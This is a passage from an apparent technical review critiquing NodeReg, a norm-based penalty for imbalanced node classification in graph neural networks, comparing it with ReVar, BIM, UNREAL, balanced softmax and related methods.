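NodeReg also trains the network on unlabelled nodes, which Yang and colleagues present as an advantage of the method. In the main Cora test, 86 of the 2,708 nodes have labels at the start, so about 97% of the nodes in the penalty are unlabelled. The network uses the same weights to compute every node's vector, and the penalty discourages weights that suit the 86 labelled nodes but give erratic outputs on the others. This could reduce overfitting even if equal norms have no special benefit. Applying the penalty only to labelled nodes would test this, but Yang and colleagues don't report doing so.

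The penalty also limits confidence on individual nodes. Cross-entropy tends to lengthen the logit vectors of correctly classified nodes, and NodeReg penalises this unless the other vectors lengthen too. On images, Sun and colleagues improved long-tailed accuracy with label over-smoothing, which stops the correct logit from rising far above the others. Limiting confidence can therefore help for reasons unrelated to differences in norm between classes.

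Norms might also affect which nodes BIM trains on. Yan and colleagues, who developed UNREAL, classify BIM as a self-training method, one that adds unlabelled nodes to the training set with labels the network predicts. If BIM selects these nodes by confidence, logit length could affect the selection even though it doesn't affect the predicted class. With seven classes, a logit vector of length 2 can give its top class a probability of at most 59%, while one of length 4 can reach 93%. A 90% threshold would therefore exclude every node whose logit vector has length 2. Lengthening rare-class vectors could bring more rare nodes into the training set. If so, the norms would matter only through the selection step, and the benefit might disappear in a plain GCN.

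Two other results suggest a general effect on overfitting. Yang and colleagues made artificial graphs in which each node's features combined a class signal with random noise. NodeReg improved accuracy on these graphs even though the two classes were equally likely, so neither was rare. The tests with changed node features weren't designed around rare classes either. Yang and colleagues attribute all these gains to more consistent norms, but none of the experiments separates the effect of equal norms from the penalty's other effects.

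Their theoretical argument doesn't settle whether equalising norms improves node classification. The proof that equal norms remove noise relies on a false assumption, that vectors of equal length within a class have zero covariance. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal lengths but differ, so their covariance isn't zero. Another proof is meant to show that equal norms spread the classes evenly over all the directions that separate them, but this also requires balanced classes. With 20 nodes at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1), every norm is 1, but the sum of squared projections is 20 in one direction and 2 in the other.

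### Variance as an alternative explanation

A classifier can perform badly on a rare class simply because a few labelled nodes represent the class poorly. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Semi-Supervised Imbalanced Node Classification from Bias-Variance Decomposition*, build a method called ReVar on this idea. In their simplified model, the features of class i scatter around a class mean with covariance Λ_i, and the classifier scores a node with feature h by its dot product with C_i, the average of the n_i labelled features in that class. Choosing different nodes to label would change C_i and therefore the score. The variance of the score is

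hᵀ Λ_i h / n_i

This variance is ten times as large with 2 labels as with 20. If two classes scatter equally, their combined variance is proportional to 1/20 + 1/2 = 0.55 when one has 20 labels and the other has 2, compared with 1/11 + 1/11 = 0.18 when each has 11. The imbalance about triples the variance for the same total number of labels. In experiments with a fixed number of training nodes, Yan, Wei and colleagues found that variance rose with the imbalance ratio.

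The rare class typically has the longer weight vector here, but its direction is less reliable. C_i acts as the class weight vector, and its average squared length is the squared length of the class mean plus the total scatter divided by n_i. If the squared length of the mean and the scatter both equal 1, the typical length is 1.22 with 2 labels and 1.02 with 20.

ReVar makes two altered copies of the graph by hiding some links and node attributes, and penalises differences between its predictions for the same node in each copy. The predictions come from the cosine similarity between nodes and class centres, so the penalty doesn't depend on their norms. ReVar's results show that large gains are possible without a penalty on norms, but they don't prove the variance explanation, because ReVar also uses unlabelled nodes, as NodeReg does, and pulls together features of the same class.

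How ReVar compares with NodeReg depends on whose experiments one uses. These are F1 scores for a GCN at R = 10, in per cent:

| Method and source of the result | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| ReVar, in NodeReg's tests | 48.1 | 69.8 |
| ReVar, in its own paper | 64.9 | 78.5 |
| BIM, in NodeReg's tests | 48.7 | 78.6 |
| BIM, in UNREAL's tests | 56.8 | 72.9 |
| BIM with NodeReg | 61.3 | 79.7 |

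The NodeReg paper's ranking of its method against others is not reliable. ReVar's own result on CiteSeer is better than that of BIM with NodeReg. On Cora, BIM alone scored 72.7% in UNREAL's tests, above the 71.3% that Yang and colleagues report for BIM with NodeReg. The set-ups differ somewhat, and even plain GCNs scored several points higher in the ReVar and UNREAL papers than in NodeReg's. The NodeReg paper's comparison of BIM with and without NodeReg is still informative, because both versions ran under the same conditions. There appears to be no independent replication of NodeReg so far.

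### Correcting frequencies, samples and structure

Balanced softmax, which builds the class frequencies into the loss, is missing from NodeReg's main comparison. Yan and colleagues included it when they tested UNREAL:

| Method | Cora F1 | CiteSeer F1 | PubMed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.7 | 28.7 | 57.0 |
| Balanced softmax | 68.7 | 53.7 | 71.5 |
| BIM | 72.7 | 56.8 | 72.9 |
| UNREAL | 76.4 | 64.9 | 73.7 |

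Changing only the loss in this way achieves 64% of BIM's gain on Cora and about 90% on the other two datasets. *NodeImport* (2026) reports similar improvements at R = 50, where balanced softmax raised F1 from 49.1% to 64.9% on CiteSeer and from 48.3% to 81.7% on PubMed. Much of the error on rare-class nodes therefore seems to come from the class frequencies that the network learns, as in image classification. Testing NodeReg with balanced softmax would show whether equalising the norms helps further once the loss accounts for those frequencies.

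Some methods instead create artificial rare-class nodes, usually by mixing the features of existing ones. Zeng, Gan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GraphIFE* that these nodes vary too much in quality. They trained GCNs on Cora and PubMed at R = 100 with several such methods. With every method except GraphSMOTE, artificial nodes contributed most of the rare classes' loss late in training. A network can therefore learn a rare class mainly from nodes that don't resemble its real members.

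GraphSMOTE's artificial nodes were the closest to real ones on PubMed, but its F1 was low, so resemblance alone wasn't enough. GraphIFE is designed to learn features that stay stable across real and artificial nodes, and it gives more weight to nodes whose direction differs more from their class average. If the average cosine similarity in a class is 0.9, a node with a similarity of 0.6 gets a weight of 1.3. The weight doesn't depend on vector length. Among the methods Zeng and colleagues compared, GraphIFE had the smallest gap in F1 between majority and minority classes.

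GraphSB (Wang et al.) focuses on the imbalanced structure of the graph. Any of these methods might even out the norms as a side effect, so their success doesn't rule out a role for norms. Measuring each class's logit norms before and after each correction would show whether accuracy improves when the norms become more equal.

### Should every node have the same norm?

ResNorm, a graph method from *Tackling Long-Tailed Distribution Issue in Graph Neural Networks via Normalization*, takes the standard deviation of the entries in each node's vector and reshapes the distribution of these values across nodes. If a vector's entries average zero, their standard deviation is proportional to its norm, so the operation is closely related to equalising norms. ResNorm improved accuracy on nodes with few links, but it isn't designed for rare classes.

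Equalising lengths can also discard useful information. Zhang and colleagues separate a node's direction from its length because the length indicates how well the node's neighbours agree. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes GeoEnergy, a method for detecting unfamiliar nodes that normalises the class weight vectors but keeps the node norms. A short vector can indicate that a node is unfamiliar, and forcing all nodes to the same length could remove that signal.
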